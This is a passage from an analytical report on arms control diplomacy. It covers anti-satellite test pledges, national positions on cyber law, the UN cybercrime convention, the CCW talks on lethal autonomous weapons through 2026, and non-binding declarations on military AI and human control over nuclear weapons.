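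The pledge spread quickly for a norm, but not to the countries that mattered most. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites with missiles from Earth, and of these only the United States has made the pledge. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, that called on all states to make the pledge. SpaceNews (2023) reported 155 votes in favour, 9 against (including Russia and China) and 9 abstentions (including India). Well over a hundred governments therefore voted for a pledge they have not made themselves. Most of them have no such missiles, so they may be more indifferent than reluctant.

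No destructive anti-satellite test from the ground is publicly known to have taken place since Russia's in 2021. Such tests were also rare before the pledge, with one each in 2007, 2008, 2019 and 2021, so five years without one is weak evidence that the pledge has restrained anyone.

Russia and China say they want a treaty that bans placing weapons in orbit. In May 2025 they named Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a missile shield with interceptors in space, as the threat the treaty should stop. The American pledge restricts the ground-launched missiles that Russia and China have tested, but does not cover those interceptors. The Lowy Institute's article concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values, and the votes fit that reading well.

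Missile defence complicates even a narrow ban, because an interceptor built to hit missiles can often hit satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a missile that can carry a payload 2,000 kilometres can lift it to an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres. Satellites are often easier to hit than missiles because their paths are predictable. Governments therefore suspect that a limit on either weapon would also limit the other. The article argues that they could ban only debris-creating tests, which have little military value, without restricting the missiles.

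No government has turned the pledge into a treaty proposal that the other powers will discuss seriously. A UN working group on responsible behaviour in space, set up in 2022, could not agree on a report. Another group is meeting for ten days a year until 2028. In July 2026 the American delegate told that group that the United States preferred voluntary rules and offered seven proposals, none of which mentioned the pledge. Congress has not written the pledge into law, so a president can drop it at any time.

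In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it operates weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). In October Russia proposed that UN members accept legal obligations not to place any weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026). Later that month China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile launched from Earth, the first known test of its kind, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). China has said it opposes the weaponisation of space. The American pledge would not have covered this test, because the weapon was fired from orbit and its target was not a satellite.

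An earlier pledge on anti-satellite weapons also failed to produce a treaty. In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put such weapons into space. The United States destroyed a satellite in a test two years later, but Congress then barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them. Congress reciprocated Soviet restraint against the wishes of President Ronald Reagan, who threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

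### National positions on international law in cyberspace

Cyberspace is the closest match to the claim about AI, because governments have published many detailed legal papers on it. UNIDIR counted 29 states with a national position, and the number has since passed thirty. In 2024 the African Union, with 55 members, and the European Union, with 27, each adopted a common position. Counting each state once, the national and regional positions cover roughly a hundred states, about half the UN's membership. However, a government that joins a regional position has not necessarily worked out its own view.

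In 2013, before almost any of the papers existed, a UN expert group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computers. The papers show which questions that agreement leaves open.

Suppose that Westria's intelligence service breaks into a ministry's computers in Norland, copies some files and damages nothing. Under France's 2019 position, this would violate Norland's sovereignty, and the African Union also treats any unauthorised access by a foreign state as unlawful. Germany would require more than negligible effects. Britain has maintained since 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle, not a separate rule of international law that a cyber operation can break. When the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller sorted the published positions in 2021, only Britain clearly rejected such a rule, but the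 states that accepted it disagreed about how much harm a violation requires.

Suppose criminals use servers in Estmark to attack Norland's hospitals, and Estmark knows but does nothing. Many governments, including those of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, think international law obliges Estmark to act, a duty lawyers call due diligence. The United States and Israel have said they do not see enough evidence of such a duty in cyberspace. All UN members have endorsed the same idea as a voluntary norm, so they disagree only about whether it is legally binding.

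A third disagreement is about countermeasures, otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Most of the papers allow Norland to respond in this way to an unlawful cyber operation. Estonia argued in 2019 that friendly states may do so on Norland's behalf, and France rejected this the same year. Several states have since supported Estonia or left the question open. Small countries with strong allies stand to gain from Estonia's view.

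Positions have converged somewhat. Both regional texts treat sovereignty as a rule and due diligence as a duty, which shifts the balance of opinion away from the British and American positions. The papers also share a vocabulary, so cyberspace provides the best support for the weak form of the claim. But much of that vocabulary comes from the *Tallinn Manual*, a book by legal experts whom the NATO-accredited centre in Estonia brought together, so governments may be borrowing more from it than from each other.

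It is less clear that legal positions affect conduct. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven major cyber operations in a 2018 article and found that the states involved mostly avoided saying which rules the attackers had broken. Most of the national papers were published later. Governments now name foreign hackers more often but still seldom cite a specific legal rule.

The UN working group on cyber security, open to all members, ran from 2021 to July 2025 and decided by consensus. It set up a directory of officials whom other governments can contact in an emergency, and it agreed on a permanent successor, which also works by consensus. In its final report, the group reaffirmed the eleven voluntary norms that states had accepted in 2015 but did not settle any of the three legal disputes. The new body has two thematic groups, neither devoted to international law.

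The group was never close to a treaty, and many of the governments with the most detailed papers did not want one. The United States and its allies maintain that existing law is enough and that governments need only explain how it applies. Publishing a position supports that argument. Russia, by contrast, has circulated outlines of a binding convention since 2011 and has published little about how existing law works. Detailed national positions therefore serve partly as an alternative to a treaty in this case.

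### The treaty that came from a different agenda

The UN produced a cyber treaty during these years, but it deals with crime rather than states' own cyber operations. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to approve a Russian proposal to negotiate a convention on cybercrime. The United States and the European Union's members voted against it. The Assembly later decided that the negotiators could settle substantive matters by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach consensus.

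The opponents lost the vote but took part in the negotiations anyway, because a treaty was now likely with or without them. They got human rights safeguards into the text and kept the list of crimes much shorter than Russia had wanted. Many provisions follow a 2001 Council of Europe convention that Russia had refused to join. In August 2024, Iran tried to remove several of the safeguards and lost each vote. The negotiators then approved the whole text by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it that December.

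Russia's proposal started this negotiation, so a national position did lead to a treaty text. The proposal succeeded where the papers on international law did not because a bare majority could open the talks and no single state could veto the result. The subject was also easier, since most governments want help from abroad in catching fraudsters. The convention does not restrict governments' own freedom to break into foreign networks, which many of them value.

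More than 60 states, including Russia, China and Britain, signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect 90 days after any 40 states have ratified it.

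## Detailed positions under a consensus rule: the talks on autonomous weapons

A bare majority was enough to start work on the cybercrime convention. A much larger majority wants rules on autonomous weapons, and governments have explained their views in unusual detail. But the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus, so they are a good test of how far detailed national positions can get when every leading power has a veto.

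Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons informally under the CCW in 2014. In 2016 the CCW's parties set up the group of experts, which has met every year since it began work in 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

### What governments brought to Geneva

The United States had a policy before the talks began. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive bans no weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the department can waive this review in urgent cases.

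China's position sounded stricter but covered much less. Its papers from 2018 and 2022 described autonomous weapons as having five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once they start, strike indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. The 2022 paper proposed banning weapons with all five. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so the ban would have left out almost everything now in development.

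In 2023 a group of mostly Latin American states submitted a full draft of a sixth CCW protocol, which would have banned autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and regulated the others. Like Norland in the invented example, these countries had a detailed treaty proposal and little of the capability it would limit. France, Germany and several other European states had already proposed a similar two-tier approach. They wanted to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to set conditions for the rest. The United States and some of its allies submitted draft articles that based every prohibition on existing humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and did not commit anyone to a treaty.

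Russia has mostly argued that states need no new rules. Jurist cites a 2024 paper in which Russia said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. That year 73 states also gave their views to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting them at the General Assembly's request.

### How the papers became a common text

The group reached its first important agreement, a set of eleven guiding principles, in 2019. It affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes. Hardly any government had to change its position to accept these points.

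In 2023 the parties gave the group the harder task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025). The last phrase let states draft the contents of a treaty without agreeing that they wanted one. The group then met for 30 days over three years, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

After hearing states' proposals in early 2024, in den Bosch combined them into a "rolling text", which he revised as delegations commented on it. He described the first version as a synthesis of states' proposals and positions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting. The European papers' two tiers also survived, and France told the same meeting that the group's final report confirmed the combination of prohibitions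 and regulations.

By 2026, governments were mostly arguing over the chair's wording instead of writing their own papers. UNODA lists five working papers for that year's sessions, and only two came from states, Egypt and Türkiye.

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text*, from the group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), opens with the understanding that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. This rule became important at the end, because a delegation could accept a clause for two years and still reject it on the last day.

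### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The choice of verbs affects which weapons this covers. If an officer sends a drone to search a valley for tanks, and it finds three and attacks one, it has clearly identified, selected and engaged a target. But if an analyst has already marked the three tanks and the drone only chooses among them, its owner could say that it identified nothing and falls outside the description. The American directive uses only "select" and "engage", so it would cover both drones.

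The word "lethal" could also exclude weapons that only destroy vehicles or injure people. The December draft kept the word but removed most of its effect, because the draft's description still covers a weapon that can be used without killing anyone.

The final description, which the group agreed in September 2026, depends on what a weapon can do. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said the group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. The CCW's 1996 protocol on landmines had used similar wording, and its word "primarily" had left a loophole. In den Bosch also distinguished between cases where military personnel pick out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, and cases where they give the weapon a category and let it select which objects to attack. The description still covers a weapon that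 works from a category.

China seems to have moved furthest on this point. The agreed description does not require a weapon to be unstoppable or to learn by itself, yet China joined the consensus and welcomed the report. India also moved: it had voted against the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023, but at the preparatory meeting it called the agreed elements a strong and carefully balanced foundation. Neither country gave up much, because the description is without prejudice to future understandings. The December draft allowed whole types of weapon to be excluded later.

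### Human control, and whether the law requires it

Many supporters of a treaty wanted the phrase "meaningful human control". The United States had long preferred "judgment", the word in its own directive, and resisted "control". The rolling text combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also listed practical measures, such as limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

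At the preparatory meeting the American delegate accepted that both control and human judgment were necessary for compliance with humanitarian law, and praised the group for explaining why. The United States had therefore changed its position on the word "control", but the phrase had also changed. The American and Turkish delegates referred to "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate", and in that word order only the judgment clearly has to be human. Italy said that people could exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly".

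States have converged much less on whether existing law already requires such control. Russia said it still holds that existing law fully applies, that human control matters, and that each state should decide what form the control takes. The United States wants to clarify how existing rules apply. Türkiye said before the report was adopted that the text's references to control create no new legal standard, and that "must" only restates duties a state already has. It added that the group's work should not be a step toward a treaty.

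Austria, by contrast, wants a protocol that distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable weapons. The ICRC argues in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that a treaty must go beyond existing law, above all by banning autonomous weapons that target people. Governments can therefore endorse the same sentence about human control while disagreeing about whether it would create new obligations.

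Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, named the definition of these weapons and human control as the main disputes and doubted that the group would reach consensus. The group did reach consensus, but the text lost many of its details on the last day of the talks.

### The last day in September

Robert in den Bosch circulated a draft of the final report in July 2026. The ICRC's paper discusses this draft paragraph by paragraph, so readers can use it to check later claims about what states removed. The draft called for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and it included specific measures for human control. The ICRC thought the draft was a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. But it no longer included a provision that restricted attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other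 objects may be lawful targets only for a time. A bus that soldiers have borrowed, for example, may become a civilian vehicle again within an hour, and a weapon acting alone could easily miss the change.

On the final day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the report, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation. They removed the requirement for predictable and reliable operation, a provision on ethical considerations, and another that provided for human review of targets identified by AI. The meeting was closed and the UN cameras were off. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number that many other countries had. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua summary of the same investigation, adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with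 the changes.

Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, reported further cuts. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, or explainability and traceability. It also refers only to humanitarian law where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. That could matter if police forces acquire these weapons, because human rights law sets stricter limits on force outside war.

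Documents and government statements support most of this account. The December rolling text mentioned ethical considerations, design and development. The ICRC's paper confirms that the July draft contained the four technical requirements. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human control. Neither country named the delegations responsible in its statement, so the evidence against the United States and Russia specifically comes from the Post's sources and Human Rights Watch.

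American diplomats removed these requirements even though Directive 3000.09 obliges the Department of Defense to follow its own AI principles, which call for traceable and reliable systems. Tan notes that several of the directive's provisions resemble those removed in Geneva. But the department can rewrite a directive without consulting other states. In June 2026 Trump had ordered it to do so within 90 days, and it had published no new version by late September. The Post had also reported that American forces used an AI chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A government that relies on such methods may not want other states to be able to cite an international standard against it, even if it follows a similar standard at home. This is an inference, since the State Department did not comment.

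The group formally adopted the report on Friday 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue, but it did not recommend negotiating a treaty.

Campaigners quickly adjusted to the weaker text. During the session, Human Rights Watch had urged states to adopt the existing draft or a stronger one, because "anything less would undo the progress that they have made". Within days it called the final text "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". The shift may have been a sensible tactic, but it makes it hard to tell what outcome the organisation would have regarded as a failure.

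### Votes and counts of supporters

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2023 | Collect states' views | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| 2024 | Hold consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| 2025 | Complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
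| 2026, in committee | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The 2026 figures are from the committee vote, which takes place before the vote in the full Assembly. The comparable figure in 2025 was 156 in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main campaign for a treaty. Support grew even though the request became more demanding. But "an instrument" need not be binding, so some of the 163 governments that voted in favour in 2026 may not want a treaty.

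*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States voted yes twice under Biden, then no under Trump. Directive 3000.09, the country's most detailed public policy on these weapons, did not change between the yes vote in 2024 and the no vote in 2025, so it would not have helped anyone predict the switch.

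Counts of pro-treaty states also depend heavily on the question asked. Reaching Critical Will (2025), the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, reported that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a narrow majority. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) cites another tally, of 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty. Only about a dozen states backed the most ambitious proposal at the conference, which would have finished the negotiations within a year.

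### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

That proposal came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted the experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol the same year. On 23 October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the conference's committee on new weapons, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

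On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Britain did not join them. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls. On the first day of the conference, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules.

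Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. The day before, Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU* that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. A clear majority still supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, but the proposal then changed step by step.

| Time | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
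|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Still under discussion | A protocol, then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
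| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Løvold is the source for the wording from Thursday onward, when much of the bargaining took place in closed meetings. By his account, the majority made most of the concessions to get Russia and the United States to agree. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the details of a treaty hardly mattered to Russia that night.

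News reports confirm the outcome but differ about who was responsible. The Guardian attributed it to Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), while Jurist and CNA blamed both Russia and the United States. These accounts are compatible if both countries opposed a treaty mandate and Russia held out longest against the word "negotiate". The Guardian also wrongly reported that the CCW had produced no new weapons law in 30 years. Its parties adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003.

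The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

The verb "elaborate" in the Geneva mandate does not rule out a treaty. The General Assembly used the same word in 2019 when it set up the committee that produced the cybercrime convention. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, and its negotiators could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. In Geneva the experts have to agree by consensus on an instrument whose form is unspecified, and then the parties have to agree, also by consensus, to make it binding.

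### Whether the detail helped

There is a good case that the talks have made progress toward a protocol. States now have a common description of an autonomous weapon, which the American delegate said had long eluded the group, and a shared requirement for control and human judgment. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted the description. The experts' task has moved from formulating elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself. If Washington or Moscow changed its policy, negotiators could start from an agreed text instead of from eleven broad principles. Similar preparation helped the drafters of the chemical weapons treaty once the leading powers were ready to give up their arsenals.

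The opposite reading is that each added detail gave opponents something else to remove. A short statement that humans must control weapons would have been hard to reject in public. A long text with separate provisions on testing, reliability, ethics and target review let two well-staffed delegations challenge them one by one. Because no provision was final until the whole text was agreed, states that had accepted a provision months earlier could not make sure it stayed in.

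The need for detailed work can also justify delay. The United States told the preparatory meeting that developing an instrument would require even more detailed legal and technical work than before, with expert subgroups and almost certainly a mandate lasting several years. Some of this is surely sincere. France, which was willing to negotiate a new instrument, also listed unresolved technical questions, including how to test the weapons and how to review modified ones. But a government that doesn't want a treaty can keep raising new questions to prolong the expert work.

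The second reading fits the content of the September report better, but neither reading explains the failure in November. Russia opposed new restrictions both before and after the group wrote the rolling text. Its final objection at the conference was to negotiating at all, so a shorter draft would probably have met the same objection. The detailed positions gave states a shared vocabulary and a workable draft, which supports the weak form of the claim, but they did not give Russia or the United States a reason to accept a legal obligation.

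### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Supporters of the CCW argue that rules on autonomous weapons need to involve the countries that make and use these weapons. South Korea told the preparatory meeting that including all major states keeps the work practical and effective. India warned against parallel sets of rules. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, so a government can support a treaty without wanting to leave the CCW. Russia called other forums counterproductive, though it has a strong interest in keeping its veto.

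Staying in the CCW may still influence countries that refuse a treaty. The United States and Russia have accepted in writing that compliance with humanitarian law requires control and human judgment. Other states can cite those words after an attack that nobody appears to have controlled. Outside the CCW, the two countries might have agreed to nothing. Switzerland has suggested an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, which could let the two countries accept some rules while refusing others.

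The argument for leaving is that the veto makes a strong protocol very unlikely, while armies are already using the weapons. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to seek rules elsewhere, and he cites reports that autonomous weapons have killed civilians in Ukraine. Before the November conference, Panama questioned the value of another group that would repeat ten years of discussions. Panama wanted to limit the meetings to five days if states renewed the old mandate.

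States that leave the CCW talks could hold their own treaty conference, as states did for landmines, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by vote. Panama also raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. That could get around a refusal to schedule negotiations, but the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus might still let one state block the result.

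A treaty without the leading powers would also be harder to enforce through public pressure than the landmine ban. Investigators can often recognise a banned mine from its remains, but a drone that chooses its own targets may look the same as one under remote control, since the difference can lie entirely in the software. A non-member could therefore deny using an autonomous weapon, and other governments might be unable to disprove it.

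States could work in the CCW until 2028 and still move the talks elsewhere later. Austria's drafters took wording from the CCW's talks on mines for the mine treaty that states concluded outside the CCW. Drafters could reuse the description of autonomous weapons in the same way, but supporters of a stronger treaty would first have to restore the provisions that the experts removed in September.

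## Non-binding declarations on military AI and the understandings between the United States and China

Two years before the United States began voting against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, it wrote a declaration on military AI and asked other governments to endorse it. Military AI is broader than autonomous weapons and includes software that sorts intelligence, plans supplies or suggests targets to an officer. Governments have so far dealt with it almost entirely through non-binding texts.

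Non-binding declarations could lead to binding agreements in two ways. Governments could collect endorsements for a common text until there is enough support to negotiate a treaty. Or rivals could make matching statements and later turn them into a binding agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963.

### The American declaration of 2023

The US State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. It consulted other governments and published a final version that November. Much of the text repeats, in places almost word for word, five ethical principles that the Department of Defense adopted for its own use in February 2020.

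| Department of Defense principle (2020) | Matching measure in the declaration (2023) |
|---|---|
| Responsible: staff exercise judgment and care | Personnel take appropriate care when they develop or use military AI |
| Equitable: the department tries to minimise unintended bias | States try to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable: methods and data are transparent and open to audit | Defence personnel can understand and audit methods and data |
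| Reliable: systems have defined uses and undergo testing throughout their lives | The same |
| Governable: people can switch off a system that misbehaves | States build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch a system off |

The declaration also calls for legal reviews, senior officials' oversight of high-consequence uses, and training so that users do not trust a machine's output too readily. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already had similar requirements.

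The declaration meets the minimum test for the middle form of the claim, that national positions produce political commitments, because its content comes from a national policy and other governments endorsed it. Counting the United States, about 45 states had joined by mid-November 2023 and 58 by late 2024. Most were American allies or partners, and China, Russia and India did not join.

Joining the declaration required little of governments. Its measures are worded as things states "should" do, and each government decides for itself what "appropriate" care or testing means. The declaration bans no weapon. It also sets up no system of reports or inspections, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any army now tests its software differently because its government joined.

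The working groups might have produced better evidence. In March 2024 delegates from about 60 countries met in Maryland and set up three groups, which were supposed to let armed forces compare how they test systems, train staff and review risky projects. The United States and Bahrain led the group on testing and assurance, Canada and Portugal the one on accountability, and Austria the one on oversight. Austria was also pressing for a treaty on autonomous weapons at the time, so it evidently didn't regard the declaration as a substitute for one.

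The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, which had gained considerable support among like-minded states, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The article gives no reason for the suspension. The most likely reason is the Trump administration's general hostility to international AI governance, although the Pentagon's own policies already required nearly everything the declaration called for it to do. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that another series of meetings could take over some of the declaration's practical work. Horowitz worked on the declaration as a Pentagon official under Biden.

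The declaration had no secretariat and no legal force, so its most important sponsor could simply stop organising meetings.

### The REAIM summits

The other series is the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands began it in 2023, with South Korea as its main partner, to discuss military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers. The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Each summit produced a non-binding text.

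| Summit | Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

Reports conflict on which summit declarations China endorsed. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, describes the first two summits together and says about 60 nations, excluding China, endorsed a blueprint. That is correct only for the 2024 summit in Seoul, where South Korea's list of endorsers did not include China. The Dutch government listed China among the endorsers of the 2023 text, which agrees with *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.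 Neither the United States nor China is on the 2026 list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry.

REAIM therefore began with the support of both leading AI powers and lost one at each of the next two summits, whereas a cascading norm would have attracted more states over time.

Total support fell less than the first reports suggested. At the summit, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the text, but RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish list has since reached 45. That is still about a quarter fewer than in Seoul.

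### Why fewer states signed in 2026

The 2026 text contains 20 principles. Among other things, they affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and call for risk assessments and rigorous testing. They also call on governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". According to Dawn, Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal commitment.

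A government might reasonably worry about promising to share its oversight rules, because a journalist or member of parliament could then ask to see them. Nobody can easily accuse it of breaking its word if it endorses only the general idea of responsible use. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

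But relations between the United States and Europe had also deteriorated. Several delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about those relations made some countries hesitate to sign joint texts. Horowitz and Kahn likewise argue that governments unsure of their relations with a great power find it hard to endorse principles it may oppose. RSIS adds that the summit took place months later than planned, by which time some momentum had been lost.

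The list of endorsers suggests that politics mattered at least as much as the wording. Britain, France, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine all signed, though all of them care about military technology and Ukraine was using AI in a war for its survival. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which depend heavily on American protection, did not. Politics may explain their absence, or they may have been reluctant to accept limits while Russia threatens them. They had just decided to leave the landmine treaty because of that threat.

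The 2026 text also adopted only two of the five main recommendations from an independent commission set up by the 2023 summit, according to RSIS. It left out the proposals for a permanent dialogue, a network of experts and a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A stronger text would probably have attracted even fewer governments.

Kenya has announced that it will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. RSIS thinks future summits may need to stop writing new documents and work on carrying out the existing ones.

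### From the summits to the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which at their initiative asked the Secretary-General in 2024 to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 for the similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, suggest that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons or are better able to address them. Negotiators therefore have fewer national positions to build on for military AI as a whole.

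In their replies, many states asked for flexible rules on how armies use AI instead of restrictions on the technology itself. Some warned that initiatives outside the UN, such as REAIM and the American declaration, could fragment the work. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended a dedicated process open to all states.

In December 2025 the Assembly took a small step in that direction with Resolution 80/58, which convened three days of informal exchanges. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, and China voted in favour.

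The United States had supported the previous year's resolution but opposed the new one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the new resolution risked starting down the path to "a global governance regime". Since the resolution only arranged a meeting, Washington was objecting mainly to the treaty that the talks might lead to. The American government apparently took the claim that declarations lead to binding rules more seriously than the evidence so far justifies.

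Participants met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. They discussed measures ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that they agreed on none of these and that Russia firmly opposed binding measures.

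Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process, and many preferred a working group open to every member. China supported a new process and criticised American oversight of AI companies. Russia said it would accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the big powers, and suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, which also decides by consensus. Earlier that year, the commission could meet only informally because the United States had objected to an agenda item on emerging technologies.

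Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might persuade the United States and Russia to join a new process on military AI, because they could block any outcome they disliked. But the same rule has held back the talks on autonomous weapons.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The leading powers have made matching statements on a much narrower subject, human control over nuclear weapons. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

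The United States put nearly the same sentence in the February 2023 version of its Political Declaration but removed it from the final version. The sentence reappeared in the 2024 REAIM text, which China did not endorse. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make a statement like the one the three Western powers had made.

China partly matched the declaration six months later, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published this sentence, and China's official summary repeated the point. This is the best example in military AI of a rival matching a declaration, although Russia has joined neither statement.

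The 2024 wording covers less than the 2022 wording. Suppose an AI system reads radar data, reports that twenty missiles are approaching and offers a president three responses. The president has six minutes and chooses one. A human has decided to use nuclear weapons, so the Biden–Xi statement seems to be satisfied. But the warning and the list of options are critical to informing the decision, and under the 2022 wording humans would have to control those too.

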